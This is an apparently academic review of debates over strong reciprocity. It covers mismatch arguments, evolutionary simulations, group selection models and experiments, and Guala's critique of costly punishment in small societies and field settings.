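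The mismatch argument comes in two versions. In the first, one-shot encounters were so rare that selection never adapted people to them, so one-shot reciprocity in modern cities and laboratories is a malfunction. In the second, such encounters may have been common, but people could not identify them reliably. One-shot reciprocity is not a malfunction in this version, because erring toward cooperation was the best policy available.

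### Why one mistake costs more than the other

Suppose a favour leaves the giver 1 unit worse off and the recipient 3 units better off. A meets B, who uses tit-for-tat, and must decide whether to do the same or always defect.

| Length of the relationship | A uses tit-for-tat | A always defects | Cost of choosing wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 rounds | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 rounds | 20 | 3 | 17 |

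Let q be the chance that the relationship will last n rounds, with only one round otherwise. Cooperating pays when q(2n − 3) > 1 − q, which means

q > 1/(2n − 2).

The threshold is 12.5% if a lasting relationship would run for five rounds and about 5.6% if it would run for ten. With ten rounds, A should cooperate even if he is 90% sure that he will never see B again. This assumes that B is willing to cooperate. If half the people A might meet always defect, the ten-round threshold doubles to about 11%.

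In *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity in one-shot encounters*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) simulated how agents would evolve if they couldn't be certain whether an interaction would be repeated. The simulations ran for 10,000 generations of 500 agents, who played prisoner's dilemmas in pairs and reproduced according to their earnings. In the main examples, half the pairs met only once. Before playing, each agent saw a cue, a number that tended to be higher if the interaction would be repeated.

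In the first set of simulations, agents drew the best possible conclusion from the cue. Those who concluded that an interaction was one-shot almost never cooperated at first, but their probability of cooperating could evolve. The ratio of benefit to cost was 3 to 1, as in the example above.

| Chance that an agent who concludes "one-shot" is wrong | Average length of repeated interactions | Cooperation that evolved among such agents |
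|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 rounds | 87% |
| 16% | 10 rounds | 96% |
| 7% | 10 rounds | 47% |

In the second set, agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed to conclude that an interaction was one-shot could evolve, and it became very large. With the same modest benefits, they cooperated in about 60% of interactions that really were one-shot and defected in only 1% of those that were repeated.

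These figures imply that agents in the second set defected once the chance of another round fell below about 8%, so strong enough evidence, such as a completely convincing promise from an experimenter, would have made them defect. In the first set, the same probability of cooperating applied to all agents who concluded that an interaction was one-shot, whether they were 51% or 99% sure. The 96% figure is therefore little evidence of how agents would evolve to behave when almost certain.

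In a critical letter, McNally and Tanner raised a different problem. The simulated agents either cooperated from the start or defected for good, whereas a real person might hesitate, defecting at first and cooperating once he sees that the relationship will continue. In the ten-round example, a hesitant A earns 3, then loses 1 when B copies his defection, then earns 2 in each of the remaining eight rounds. His total is 18, only 2 less than if he had cooperated from the start. Cooperating from the start is then better only if the chance of a lasting relationship is above one third.

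Delton and colleagues, in *Reply to McNally and Tanner* (2011), answer that hesitant strategies would weaken selection for generosity but not reverse it. In the example it does reverse, because hesitating earns more than cooperating at once when the chance of a lasting relationship is 16%. They also point out that a hesitant strategy can't represent people who are generous on the first move. That is true, but it doesn't explain why selection would have favoured such people over hesitant ones. In 2014 Zefferman concluded that direct reciprocity under uncertainty does not explain one-shot cooperation, and Efferson and colleagues cite his work as evidence that more flexible strategies undermine cooperation.

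The simulations also cover only half of strong reciprocity. Agents could help or refuse to help, but they could not pay to punish anyone.

### Can people tell when there is no future?

Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, reply that if people were misapplying habits from repeated interactions, they should behave in much the same way whether or not an encounter could affect later ones. But most responders in the ultimatum game became tougher when proposers could see their record, and people generally cooperate more with partners they will meet again.

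People's emotions, not just their reasoning, seem to distinguish between repeated and one-shot interactions. Fehr and Henrich asked 172 students whether they felt angrier when a long-term partner cheated them than when a stranger did. About 80% reported much stronger anger at the long-term partner. People also adjust quickly to changes in costs. When researchers made rewarding and punishing five times as expensive in a gift-exchange experiment, employers immediately did less of both. Workers expected this and made less effort.

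An ultimatum game with several responders required subtler reasoning, because the proposer still gets his share if any responder accepts, so one refusal may not punish him. Responders rejected offers of 20% about 80% of the time when alone, but only 15% of the time when there were five. Those who expected all the others to refuse rejected low offers as often as lone responders did. This suggests that many people refuse in order to punish, since a responder who only wanted to protect his pride could have refused whatever the others did.

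These results are strong evidence against the idea that people follow one rule regardless of the situation. They are weaker evidence against a disposition to reciprocate that responds to the prospect of future interaction but never disappears. In the first set of simulations by Delton and colleagues, agents began by cooperating almost always when they expected to interact again, and evolved to cooperate less often, but still frequently, when they did not.

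Fehr and Henrich anticipated this defence. After a series of one-shot public goods games, they asked 120 subjects whether they had believed they would meet new people in every period and remain anonymous. Ninety-six per cent said they had. But subjects could answer only yes or no, so someone who thought there was a 6% chance that the experimenter was lying might well have answered yes. In the ten-round example above, a 6% chance is just enough to justify cooperating.

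They also argue from the continuation probability, the chance that two people will meet again. If cooperation is beneficial only when this probability is above 0.7, selection should favour people who cooperate above that level and defect below it. Someone who can recognise that 0.5 is too low should also recognise that zero is too low. A defender of the mismatch argument therefore has to claim that ancestral humans hardly ever had evidence strong enough to put the probability near zero. Delton and colleagues make roughly this claim, pointing out that two people might always meet again as long as both are alive.

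Fehr and Henrich think our ancestors often had such evidence. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, people typically lived in bands of about 25 but travelled widely to visit trading partners and find spouses. The birthplaces of husbands and wives were 70 kilometres apart on average, and someone searching for a spouse over such distances might encounter 1,500 people. In the drought of 1952, seven groups gathered at a water hole that many of them had not used in living memory. In Australia, people travelled hundreds of miles to get wood for spears, and many groups had rituals for admitting strangers to a camp and usually killed strangers who did not perform them.

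This evidence weakens the claim that people almost never met strangers. Delton and colleagues don't need that claim, since half the pairs in their main examples met only once. The rituals matter more to their argument, because they suggest that people could recognise strangers and knew that trusting them was dangerous. If people could lose 17 units by trusting the wrong stranger, instead of 1, the two mistakes would be equally harmful in the ten-round example. But records of recent foragers are uncertain evidence about the distant past, and Fehr and Henrich acknowledge that their survey lacks systematic rigour.

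Fehr and Henrich also point out that many other primates live in small groups and interact repeatedly, yet researchers have not observed anything close to strong reciprocity in them. Repeated interaction therefore can't be the whole explanation, although humans may differ from other primates in how far reputations travel. Guala suspects that language and culture are important here. Fehr and Henrich also ask why a shared evolutionary past would leave some people strongly reciprocal and others completely selfish. The mismatch argument doesn't obviously explain such differences, though it doesn't rule them out.

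### Selection between groups

Gintis's 2000 model explains why both selfish people and strong reciprocators might persist. When famine or war threatens to destroy a group, its selfish members lose their reason to cooperate, because the group may not last long enough for them to receive later favours. Strong reciprocators continue to cooperate, so groups with many of them are more likely to survive, even though selfish members do better than reciprocators within each group.

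Suppose half the groups in a region have 80 reciprocators and 20 selfish members, while the other half have 20 reciprocators and 80 selfish members. Because reciprocity puts them at a disadvantage, reciprocators leave 0.9 offspring for each one that a selfish member leaves. After one generation, the reciprocators' share falls from 80% to about 78% in the more cooperative groups and from 20% to about 18% in the others. If a famine then strikes, and 80% of the more cooperative groups survive but only 40% of the others, reciprocators make up about 57% of the survivors. Their share of the region's population has risen from 50%, even though it fell within every group.

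If every group instead starts with 50 reciprocators and 50 selfish members, all groups are equally likely to survive. The famine then gives reciprocators no advantage, and their share falls to about 47%. Selection between groups therefore depends on differences between them, which migration tends to reduce.

Advocates of these models offer several reasons why differences between groups might last, or why reciprocity might not need large differences. For example, if people tend to copy what most of their group does, newcomers adopt local customs instead of diluting them. Henrich and Boyd showed that even weak conformity can keep cooperation and punishment stable.

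Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson found another reason, which is that punishers lose little when free-riders are rare. If contributing to the group and punishing a free-rider each lower a person's payoff by 2 units, a contributor loses 2 units every period however well others behave, while a punisher who meets one free-rider in 50 periods loses an average of only 0.04 units per period by punishing. Once cooperation is common, selection within the group hardly works against punishers, so even weak selection between groups can preserve them.

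In 2004, Bowles and Gintis published a model in which strong reciprocity could spread without groups dying out. The model had three types of people: selfish people who broke a cooperative norm, cooperators who followed it but never punished, and strong reciprocators who followed it and punished violators. In simulations meant to resemble human life before agriculture, strong reciprocators usually spread from small numbers, and all three types could then coexist. Punishment reduced the advantage of being selfish, but cooperators still did better than the strong reciprocators in their own group.

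Such models show only that strong reciprocity could have evolved through selection between groups. Price (2008) values the data in the work he reviews but finds no convincing case that human cooperation required group selection. In *The Evolutionary Foundations of Strong Reciprocity*, Alexander (2005) doubts Fehr and Henrich's suggestion that humans evolved specialised mental machinery for strong reciprocity, and thinks its foundations are more likely to be cultural than biological.

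### Intuition or deliberation?

People might also acquire the mismatch during their own lives. According to the social heuristics hypothesis, selfish people find that cooperation benefits them in everyday relationships and make it a habit. In an unfamiliar one-shot game they cooperate intuitively, and realise that defecting would earn them more only if they think about it. On the rival self-control account, people's first impulse is selfish and thinking helps them resist it.

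Isler, Gächter and colleagues (2021), in *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions and weak social heuristics*, tested both ideas with 3,653 people in Britain. Participants played one of two versions of a one-shot public goods game in groups of four. In the provision version, each person had 10 tokens and could contribute them to a common pot. In the maintenance version, the pot already held 40 tokens and each person could take out up to 10. The incentives were the same in both versions, since leaving a token in the pot had the same effect as contributing one.

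Some participants had to decide quickly, while others had to wait at least 10 seconds. If cooperation is a habit that disappears on reflection, those who decided quickly should have contributed more.

| | Average contribution under time pressure | Average contribution after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| First study (10-second limit) | 6.31 | 6.43 |
| Second study (5-second limit) | 6.20 | 6.50 |

The difference in the first study was not statistically significant. In the second study it was significant, but in the opposite direction from what the social heuristics hypothesis predicts. The whole effect came from the maintenance version, in which people left less in the pot when they had to hurry. Time pressure made no difference to average contributions in the provision version. The share of people who contributed nothing in that version was 0.8% under time pressure and 4.8% after a delay, which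 gives the hypothesis some support, but Isler and colleagues had not planned this comparison.

The effects of hurrying were small compared with how much people contributed after thinking. Across both studies, people who had to wait contributed 67% of their tokens in the provision version and left 63% of them in the pot in the maintenance version. Isler and colleagues attribute these contributions to strong reciprocity. They asked people what they expected the others to contribute and had them fill in a contribution table like those described earlier. From these answers, they classed 63% of people as conditional cooperators in the provision version and 52% in the maintenance version. Combining each person's table and expectations predicted their actual contribution to within one token in 57% of cases.

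This evidence for strong reciprocity has some gaps. Only 44% of participants in the provision version, and 62% in the maintenance version, correctly identified the choice that would earn them the most. Those who did still contributed 6.1 tokens on average, compared with 6.6 for the rest, so confusion can't explain most of the cooperation. But what people expected others to contribute correlated with their own contributions about as strongly among those classed as free-riders (0.68) as among conditional cooperators (0.65). Someone who entered zero throughout his contribution table should not contribute more when he expects more from others. Perhaps some people decide what to give and then assume that others will do the same.

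The experiment counts against the idea that one-shot cooperation is mainly a quick habit that people abandon when they think. It doesn't show whether the disposition to cooperate evolved in repeated interactions. The agents in Delton's first set of simulations could believe that an interaction was one-shot and still cooperate, so more time to think would not necessarily have made them defect.

### When neither mechanism is enough

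Efferson and colleagues question the mismatch argument's premise that repeated interaction would have produced cooperation among our ancestors. Their models use the sequential transfer game described earlier, in which players can send any part of what they have. A strategy consists of an opening transfer and a rule for responding to the partner's latest transfer.

Suppose each player has 10 units per game. The following rules are examples of the main kinds of reciprocity. Under all of them, a player transfers more when the other player has transferred more.

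| Rule | Reply to 0 | Reply to 5 | Reply to 10 | Where two such players end up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reciprocity | 0 | 5 | 10 | At the opening transfer |
| Escalating reciprocity | 2 | 6 | 10 | Both send 10 |
| De-escalating reciprocity | 0 | 4 | 8 | Both send 0 |
| Ambiguous reciprocity | 2 | 4 | 6 | Both send about 3.3 |

An ambiguous reciprocator gives more than a stingy partner but less than a very generous one. Tit-for-tat players in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma can't choose an intermediate level of generosity, because they can only cooperate or defect.

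When escalating players are common, they all send 10, so nobody can tell a strict escalator from a lenient one. The strict escalator in the table reduces his transfer by 0.8 for every unit his partner holds back. Since the experimenter doubles transfers, the partner saves 1 and loses 1.6. A more lenient escalator, who answers 0 with 8 and 10 with 10, reduces his transfer by only 0.2 per unit, so the partner saves 1 and loses 0.4. A partner gains by holding back against any escalator who answers 0 with more than 5.

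As long as everyone sends 10, selection doesn't favour strict escalators over lenient ones, so the population can drift towards leniency by chance. Ambiguous reciprocators can then spread by giving a little less, but de-escalating players replace them and cooperation collapses. Efferson and colleagues found that even a tiny amount of drift could start this process.

In simulated populations of 40 groups with 24 members each, repeated interaction alone never sustained much cooperation when ambiguous reciprocity was possible. The simulations covered 936 combinations of assumptions. Raising the number of interactions between partners from 100 to 1,000 made little or no difference.

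Competition between groups did not reliably sustain cooperation on its own either, because it worked only if few people migrated, the richer group was very likely to win, and people migrated before playing the game. People who migrated afterwards took their gains with them, so a cooperative group lost some of the wealth that would have helped it win.

Repeated interaction and competition between groups together often produced far more cooperation than the sum of their separate effects. Repeated interaction gave cooperative players an advantage that drift could easily destroy, and competition between groups helped preserve it. This happened even though differences between groups made up only about 4% to 7% of all the variation in strategies. But the combination did not produce high cooperation under every set of assumptions.

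Efferson and colleagues compared their models with an experiment among the Ngenika and the Perepka, two groups of farmers living about 30 kilometres apart in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea. Nobody remembered any hostility between them. Pairs played the same game once, with 5 kina each, roughly half a high daily wage for a labourer. Players knew which group their partner belonged to but not who the partner was. Second movers stated how much they would return for every possible transfer.

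First movers sent more to members of their own group, with about six times the odds of making a larger transfer. Second movers returned more when they received more, whichever group their partner came from, but they escalated with members of their own group and de-escalated with outsiders. Only models that combined both mechanisms reliably predicted this pattern.

The experiment gives weaker support to the combined explanation than this suggests. A believer in the mismatch argument would also expect people to cooperate more within their own group, because they would usually have met its members again. Efferson and colleagues can count the result against that argument only because repeated interaction failed to produce cooperation in their models. Players in those models couldn't choose their partners or learn how a partner had treated other people, both of which might have put players who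 held back at a disadvantage. The results are a serious problem for explanations based on repeated dealings between two people, but less of one for explanations based on reputation.

Another model, in *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2025), combines three mechanisms in a strategy called "integrated strong reciprocity". A player helps his next partner after someone has helped him, helps partners with a good reputation, and gives up some of his own payoff to punish partners with a bad one. Everyone can see these reputations, and players who follow the strategy keep a good one.

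In the model, such players can coexist with people who always defect. With a benefit of 4, a cost of 1 and no punishment, they make up two thirds of this mixed population. Punishment raises their share and, if it is efficient enough, the average payoff too. The defectors help keep the mixture stable because people who help everybody also help defectors, which gives them a bad reputation and exposes them to punishment. Without defectors, these unconditional helpers would keep their good reputation and could gradually replace the punishers.

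The behaviour in this model is called strong reciprocity, but it doesn't fit Fehr and Henrich's definition, which requires that the reciprocator gain nothing materially, now or later. Two players may meet only once, but each can profit from his reputation when he meets his next partner. The model also describes strategies, not motives, and assumes that nobody misjudges a reputation. It shows that a mixture of helping and punishing can be stable when reputations are public, but it can't explain why someone returns a favour in complete anonymity.

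### Motive and evolutionary history

If the mismatch argument is right, it explains why people came to return favours to strangers, but it doesn't imply that they are secretly calculating. Delton and colleagues suggest that selection may have made people generous even where they see no prospect of gain, because generosity benefited the giver on average. Such people would be strong reciprocators in their motives, even though those motives evolved through such benefits.

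But one version of the argument would change how we describe the motive. The agents in Delton's second set of simulations cooperated in one-shot encounters because they mistakenly believed they would meet again. If they were people hoping for a later reward, they would be weak reciprocators with false beliefs. Agents in the first set could cooperate while believing they would not meet again, as a strong reciprocator does. The same evolutionary pressure produced both kinds of agent, so we can't infer from it alone which kind people are. The 96% of subjects who said they believed the instructions seem more like the agents in the first set, although they may have had small or unconscious doubts.

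The biologists West, El Mouden and Gardner complained in 2011 that advocates of strong reciprocity had confused these questions. Saying that people punish cheats because they are strong reciprocators describes what people are like, but doesn't explain why selection favoured such people. In his commentary on Guala, Barclay made the related point that behaviour can bring a person evolutionary benefits without being psychologically selfish. Evidence of unselfish motives therefore doesn't refute Trivers's theory.

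The complaint does not apply to everything the advocates wrote. In 2003, Fehr and Henrich explicitly separated the two kinds of explanation and said that strong reciprocity would matter just as much in modern societies even if the mismatch argument were true. But in the same paper they defined a reciprocal altruist as someone who helps only when he expects a net benefit in the long run, which turns Trivers's evolutionary theory into a description of a calculating person. Barclay's two friends, who help each other out of genuine concern, would not count as reciprocal altruists under this definition, although Trivers's theory could explain why such friendships evolved.

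Guala accepts most of the complaint but thinks that weak reciprocity theorists also mix the two levels. Economists' models of repeated games describe people who have selfish preferences and plan ahead, so the models contain claims about motives. Guala objects that theorists have too often protected these models from criticism by saying that people merely behave as if they were calculating. He would prefer models with realistic motives that still give repeated interaction and reputation an important role.

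Even if motive and origin are separate questions, the origin of strong reciprocity could affect how common it remains. Fehr and Henrich point out that if it was advantageous only because our ancestors kept meeting the same people, selection should make it rarer now that encounters between strangers are common. In Gintis's model, it can persist alongside selfishness, but only while groups keep facing threats that cooperative groups are more likely to survive.

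## Does costly punishment sustain cooperation outside the laboratory?

In most punishment experiments, a free-rider can't find out who fined him and can't hit back, but a villager who confronts a neighbour has no such protection. Guala therefore doubts that costly punishment of free-riders is as common outside the laboratory as the experiments suggest, or that cooperation depends on it. His argument covers only punishment. He thinks the evidence for returned favours is better, and he accepts that free-riders make people angry.

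### Two readings of the experiments

Guala accepts what he calls the narrow reading of punishment experiments, which is that they measure motives. If someone spends 1 unit to take 3 from a free-rider he will never meet again, the experimenter learns something about his attitude to free-riding.

On the wide reading, the experiments also reproduce what keeps people cooperating in everyday life. Fehr and Gächter wrote in 2000 that punishing free-riders "also plays an important role in real life". In 2004 Fehr and the economist Colin Camerer suggested that small groups may not need formal rules about sharing food if enough members are willing to punish those who don't share.

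Evidence that people will pay to punish free-riders (the narrow reading) doesn't establish that such punishment sustains cooperation outside the laboratory (the wide reading). Suppose 60% of the people in a village would pay to fine an anonymous free-rider. The village might still maintain its wells because anyone who shirks loses his neighbours' help, in which case nobody would need to pay to punish.

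Taking the same games to remote villages doesn't solve this problem. The experimenter still sets the rules, and players can't gossip, move away or ask their relatives for support. Guala prefers natural field experiments, in which people don't know they are taking part and can respond in any of their usual ways. When he wrote his article, he believed nobody had done one on costly punishment.

### Absolute and relative cost

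Guala separates two kinds of cost to judge whether punishment outside the laboratory is costly. Suppose one farmer in a village wastes water, and stopping him takes 2 units of effort. Once he stops, the other ten farmers all have more water.

| | Punisher's net gain | Net gain of each farmer who didn't punish | Absolute cost? | Relative cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One farmer punishes, and each of the ten gains 3 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 | No | Yes |
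| One farmer punishes, and each of the ten gains 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| All ten share the effort, and each gains 3 | 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 | (Everyone punished) | No | No |

Punishment has an absolute cost when it leaves the punisher worse off than if he had done nothing, which self-interest can't explain. It has a relative cost when he does worse than those who left the job to him. If the cost is only relative, a selfish farmer might still punish, although he would rather someone else did it. Over generations, selection within the village would favour the farmers who stood aside. Neither problem arises when everyone shares the effort.

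These losses are hard to measure in real life because the benefits of punishing often come late. A man who gets hurt in a fight may be safer for years because people fear him. Even a clear absolute loss wouldn't prove that the punisher was a strong reciprocator in Fehr and Schmidt's sense, since he may have wrongly expected to gain.

Guala counts only material costs, so the distress of confronting a neighbour matters only if it leaves the punisher materially worse off. In a commentary on his article, van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing reply that punishment can have large hidden costs even when it seems to cost little. An outcast may turn to crime, or the group may lose one of its best defenders. They point out that students rarely report a free-rider in a joint project, though reporting him seems to cost almost nothing.

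Samuel Bowles, Robert Boyd and two co-authors also object that punishment counts as strong reciprocity if its cost exceeds the punisher's own benefit, even slightly. Guala accepts that small costs count, but argues that a theory of very low-cost punishment would lead to almost the same policy advice as weak reciprocity. That may be true, but it concerns how useful the theory is, not whether people punish at a loss.

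### Punishment in small societies

Advocates of strong reciprocity often cite studies of small societies without police or courts as evidence that costly punishment sustains cooperation. Guala checked their references and found that several didn't support the claim. One, a survey by the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, describes sanctions ranging from ridicule and gossip to ostracism and killing. It shows that such societies punish people, but not that the punishers lose anything by doing so.

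In a 2005 study of 171 episodes among the Ju/'hoansi, a !Kung people of the Kalahari, the anthropologist Polly Wiessner estimated that punishment had bad consequences for the punishers in 8% of cases. She saw this as cautious support for strong reciprocity.

Guala objects that Wiessner's "bad consequences" included broken relationships and the loss of a group member through ostracism. Only 2% of the episodes involved physical confrontation, and none led to serious injury. No case about sharing or economic free-riding ended badly for the punisher. He concludes that the material cost to punishers was close to zero.

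His objection is only partly convincing. The loss of a group member falls on the whole group rather than on one punisher, but a broken relationship may harm the punisher individually, especially where people depend on one another for food. Guala himself says that ostracism harms people materially because they lose the protection of their relatives. A punisher loses fewer relationships than an outcast does, but may still be harmed by losing them.

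In her own commentary, Wiessner counts six costly cases out of 124, or about 5%, and does not explain why these figures differ from the earlier ones. Three were about land, two about sexual promiscuity and one about removing an ageing leader. In each case, more than five people shared the cost. She thinks doing nothing would probably have cost more in the land and sex disputes. If so, five of the six cases involved no absolute cost.

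Wiessner also reports that the Ju/'hoansi despise people who often punish harshly, and call such a person a "biting thing". When people criticised someone in a camp leader's presence, he stayed out of the conversation 62% of the time, to keep his influence for later mediation. Harsh punishers were therefore unlikely to be trying to build a good reputation, and they probably suffered social harm that a count of injuries would miss.

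### Cephu's nets

Guala's main example of punishment that requires little sacrifice from the punishers comes from Colin Turnbull's 1961 study of the Mbuti, who hunt in the forests of central Congo. The women drive animals towards a long arc of nets, and the hunter who spears a trapped animal decides how to divide the meat. Cephu, an unpopular family head, had a poor position at the edge of the arc. During one hunt he secretly moved his net in front of the others and caught the first animal. This improved his own chances but made the group less likely to catch anything.

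The other hunters noticed and criticised Cephu behind his back, younger men insulted him, and the camp held a meeting. When he claimed that he deserved a better place because he was a chief, another headman calmly invited him to leave. Cephu's three or four families couldn't hunt effectively alone, so he apologised and offered to give up the meat. The others searched his group's huts and took all of it, including what was in his wife's cooking pot. Later, someone brought his family food, and Cephu rejoined the group that evening. His families eventually left for another Mbuti group.

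The hunters who punished the cheat risked little, because almost everyone else was on their side. They also ate the meat, whereas fines in most experiments destroy money. We can't tell from the story whether this was strong or weak reciprocity, because the hunters may have been furious, but they also got a meal and discouraged cheating at future hunts.

### Harder cases for Guala

In a commentary, Boehm reports on 50 foraging societies that he considers similar to those of the late Ice Age. Records show capital punishment in 24 of them. Eleven societies executed people for intimidating the group through sorcery and five for repeated murder, but only one for theft and one for cheating over meat. The real numbers may be higher, because colonial governments treated executions as murder, which gave people reason to hide them.

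In six of ten societies Boehm studied more closely, the group asked a close relative of the offender to kill him, so that the family would not seek revenge. The executioner lost a relative and ran some risk, while the rest of the group gained safety. This left him worse off than the others, and perhaps worse off than if he had refused. But the group chose him because of his family ties, so his act doesn't show he was more eager to punish than anyone else.

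Bowles and his co-authors give further examples. Among the Turkana, African herders, men beat members of their own age group for cowardice in war, even if the cowardice did not harm the punishers personally. Among the Aranda of central Australia, elders sent young men to execute offenders. In two recorded cases, the offender's relatives thought the execution unjustified and killed the young men who carried it out.

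Guala replies that the Turkana study doesn't measure what punishers lose by punishing, and that the community's support probably reduces that loss. He accepts that punishers among the Aranda sometimes died, but says this doesn't show that such executions improved cooperation. The motives of the young men who carried them out are also unclear, since they were following the elders' orders and may have had more to fear from refusing.

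People in small societies certainly seem to consider the risk of punishing someone. Among the Tsimane, who farm in the Bolivian lowlands, one man committed two murders. Von Rueden and Gurven report that his own village was too afraid of him to act. After the second murder, another village with more influential men sentenced him to a public whipping. Considering the risk doesn't make punishers selfish, because a person who is willing to sacrifice something for justice may still find the sacrifice too great, as employers did in the gift-exchange experiment described earlier.

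Advocates of strong reciprocity disagree about its role in small societies. Gintis and Fehr say that anthropologists have confirmed that it routinely plays a role there. Henrich and Chudek say that Guala has misunderstood their research programme, which includes many models without costly punishment by individuals acting on their own. They accept that small societies don't maintain their norms through such punishment. In the cross-cultural experiments they describe, communities of fewer than about 50 people did little or no costly punishment, while larger communities did more.

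This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that individual costly punishment sustained cooperation in early foraging bands. It does not settle whether such punishment matters in larger societies, where cooperation is harder to explain by weak reciprocity.

### When punished players can strike back

Guala thinks fear of revenge is one reason people avoid punishing on their own. He cites experiments by Denant-Boemont and colleagues (2007) and Nikiforakis (2008), in which players could pay to punish those who had punished them. Players took revenge for about a quarter of the punishments. Contributions declined much as they do in games without punishment, and total earnings were among the lowest in any public goods experiment.

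Revenge makes a large difference because it adds to the losses from punishment. Suppose each unit spent on punishment takes 3 from the target, so a player who spends 2 units takes 6 from a free-rider. If the free-rider does the same in return, the punisher loses another 6. With a one-in-four chance of revenge, the punisher loses 2 + 6/4 = 3.5 units on average, compared with 2 if revenge is impossible. When revenge does follow, each player loses 8 units, for a total of 16.

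Nikiforakis points out in a commentary that revenge can be rational, because a free-rider who will meet the same people again may retaliate so that they leave him alone in future. That would be weak reciprocity. If he retaliates with nothing to gain, because he feels badly treated, he is a strong reciprocator too. Strong reciprocity can therefore destroy cooperation as well as protect it. These experiments can't show which motive a player had if he expected further rounds.

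Nikiforakis also describes a later experiment with Dirk Engelmann, in which players could carry on long feuds. Complete free-riders were no more likely to be punished than cooperators, yet people contributed more than they usually do in games without punishment. He suggests that some people refrained from free-riding because they feared starting a feud. If so, the possibility of costly punishment can support cooperation even where people seldom punish and feuds do a lot of damage.

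He also concludes that little punishment among foragers doesn't imply that strangers rarely punish one another. A punisher in a small society may lose a valuable partner and face years of revenge, but both are less likely between strangers in a city.

### Making punishment cheap

Groups that manage shared resources successfully often avoid these problems by organising punishment. The Alpine charters described earlier gave villagers a long future together and also changed the incentives to punish. Guala explains that villages appointed guards to watch the common pastures and let them keep a third of each fine. Villagers who reported offences were also rewarded. Guards could therefore profit from punishing even if they didn't care about justice. Outsiders caught trespassing paid most of the fines, and a local court settled disputes between villagers.

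The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found similar arrangements around the world. In her commentary, she says that lasting institutions tend to begin with a gentle reminder and become severe only if someone keeps breaking the rules. In her own experiments, players who could fine one another did so too much, and they often fined people who had cooperated, perhaps in "blind revenge" for earlier fines. When players could talk and agree on their own rules, they seldom used fines and earned close to the maximum.

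Gintis and Fehr reply that organised punishment still depends on people who want to see free-riders punished. Guala largely agrees. He thinks anger at free-riders helps people create and support institutions that punish them, but that these institutions work because they require little sacrifice from those who punish. For example, a guard hired by angry villagers still does his daily work for pay.

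The philosopher Alejandro Rosas thinks this gives weak reciprocity too much credit. People can't stop a tax evader by not paying their own taxes, since that would hurt everyone else too. Rosas argues that if withdrawing cooperation had been enough, nobody would have needed to invent guards and fines. His argument shows that public goods may require targeted punishment. But a paid guard has a selfish reason to punish, so the need for punishment isn't evidence of strong reciprocity.

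### If the threat works, punishment should be rare

Several commentators argue that strong reciprocity predicts that punishment will be rare. Gintis and Fehr point out that most American taxpayers never pay a penalty for tax evasion, but nobody concludes from this that penalties don't matter.

The same reasoning applies to the four-person public goods game described earlier, in which a free-rider gains 12 units by keeping his money. Suppose the other three might respond by together spending 6 units to take 18 from him. He does better by contributing if he thinks the chance of this is above two thirds. If he contributes, the others spend nothing, and an observer sees no punishment.

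Gächter supports the argument with an experiment in which groups of three played a public goods game for 50 rounds. Seventeen groups could punish and another 17 couldn't. Each player had 20 tokens per round.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, rounds 26–50 | 6.4 tokens | 17.6 tokens |
| Share of possible punishments carried out, rounds 1–25 | – | 14.2% |
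| Share of possible punishments carried out, rounds 26–50 | – | 5.1% |

After round 18, nobody in the group with the median level of cooperation punished anyone, and everyone contributed the full amount. An observer who arrived in round 30 might have concluded that punishment played no part in sustaining cooperation.

Guala complains that advocates once presented costly punishment as an established fact and now say that one shouldn't expect to see it. He also notes that players in this experiment kept the same partners for 50 rounds, so they could build reputations. In the last round, contributions fell, punishment rose, and average earnings dropped to the level of the groups without punishment.

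The last round is good evidence that some players were strong reciprocators, because they paid to punish when they had nothing left to gain. It gives less support to the wide reading, because the players who stopped contributing apparently didn't expect anyone to punish them in that round. The prospect of future rounds had probably helped to keep them contributing.

If someone threatens punishment but never carries it out, the threat alone doesn't show whether they are a strong or a weak reciprocator. In a 2010 draft of his article, Guala defines a weak reciprocator as someone who chooses only strategies that belong to a Nash equilibrium. In a long relationship, a threat of costly punishment can be part of such a strategy, because the punisher may gain more from years of better behaviour than they lose by punishing once. A selfish person could therefore make the same threat as an angry one.

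Punishment may also be rare because people are unsure who deserves it. In everyday life they can't always tell whether someone broke a rule by accident. The psychologist Yoella Bereby-Meyer describes ultimatum experiments in which responders accepted lower offers when they didn't know how much money the proposer had to divide, apparently giving proposers the benefit of the doubt. Proposers with large sums took advantage of this. If this explanation is right, rare punishment is a sign that free-riders are going unpunished.

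An anthropologist who sees people cooperating without punishment can't tell these explanations apart. Johnson suggests that researchers intervene, either by giving people a new opportunity to punish or by breaking a rule and watching how others react.

### Field experiments on voters and commuters

Johnson takes a 2008 study by Gerber and colleagues as evidence that the chance of costly punishment increases cooperation outside the laboratory. The researchers told randomly chosen American citizens that after the next election, other citizens would learn whether they had voted. Turnout was about 8 percentage points, or 27%, higher than in the control group.

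But the researchers didn't observe anyone punishing a non-voter, let alone sacrificing anything to do so. As Guala replies, the result shows that people care about their reputations. A voter could have been entirely selfish and voted only to avoid trouble with his neighbours, who might have given up nothing by disapproving of non-voters. The experiment therefore doesn't distinguish strong from weak reciprocity in either the voters or their potential punishers.

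Balafoutas and Nikiforakis ran a field experiment in Athens, which Nikiforakis describes in his commentary. They staged 300 violations of two common norms at a central underground station, where someone either dropped litter or stood on the left side of an escalator. Other passengers, who didn't know they were in an experiment, punished the offender in 35 cases, or 11.7%. The rate was 19.3% for standing on the left but only 4% for littering, although the norm against littering was better established. In questionnaires, people said they worried about how an offender might react, and they thought litterers were more likely to strike back.

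This is better evidence of strong reciprocity than the voting study, because a passenger who confronts a stranger at a busy station can expect little in return. The littering cases are the clearest evidence. Someone who tells a person to move aside on an escalator may just want to walk past, whereas a passenger who objects to litter gains much less. But very few passengers objected to litter, and some of them may have hoped to impress a companion.

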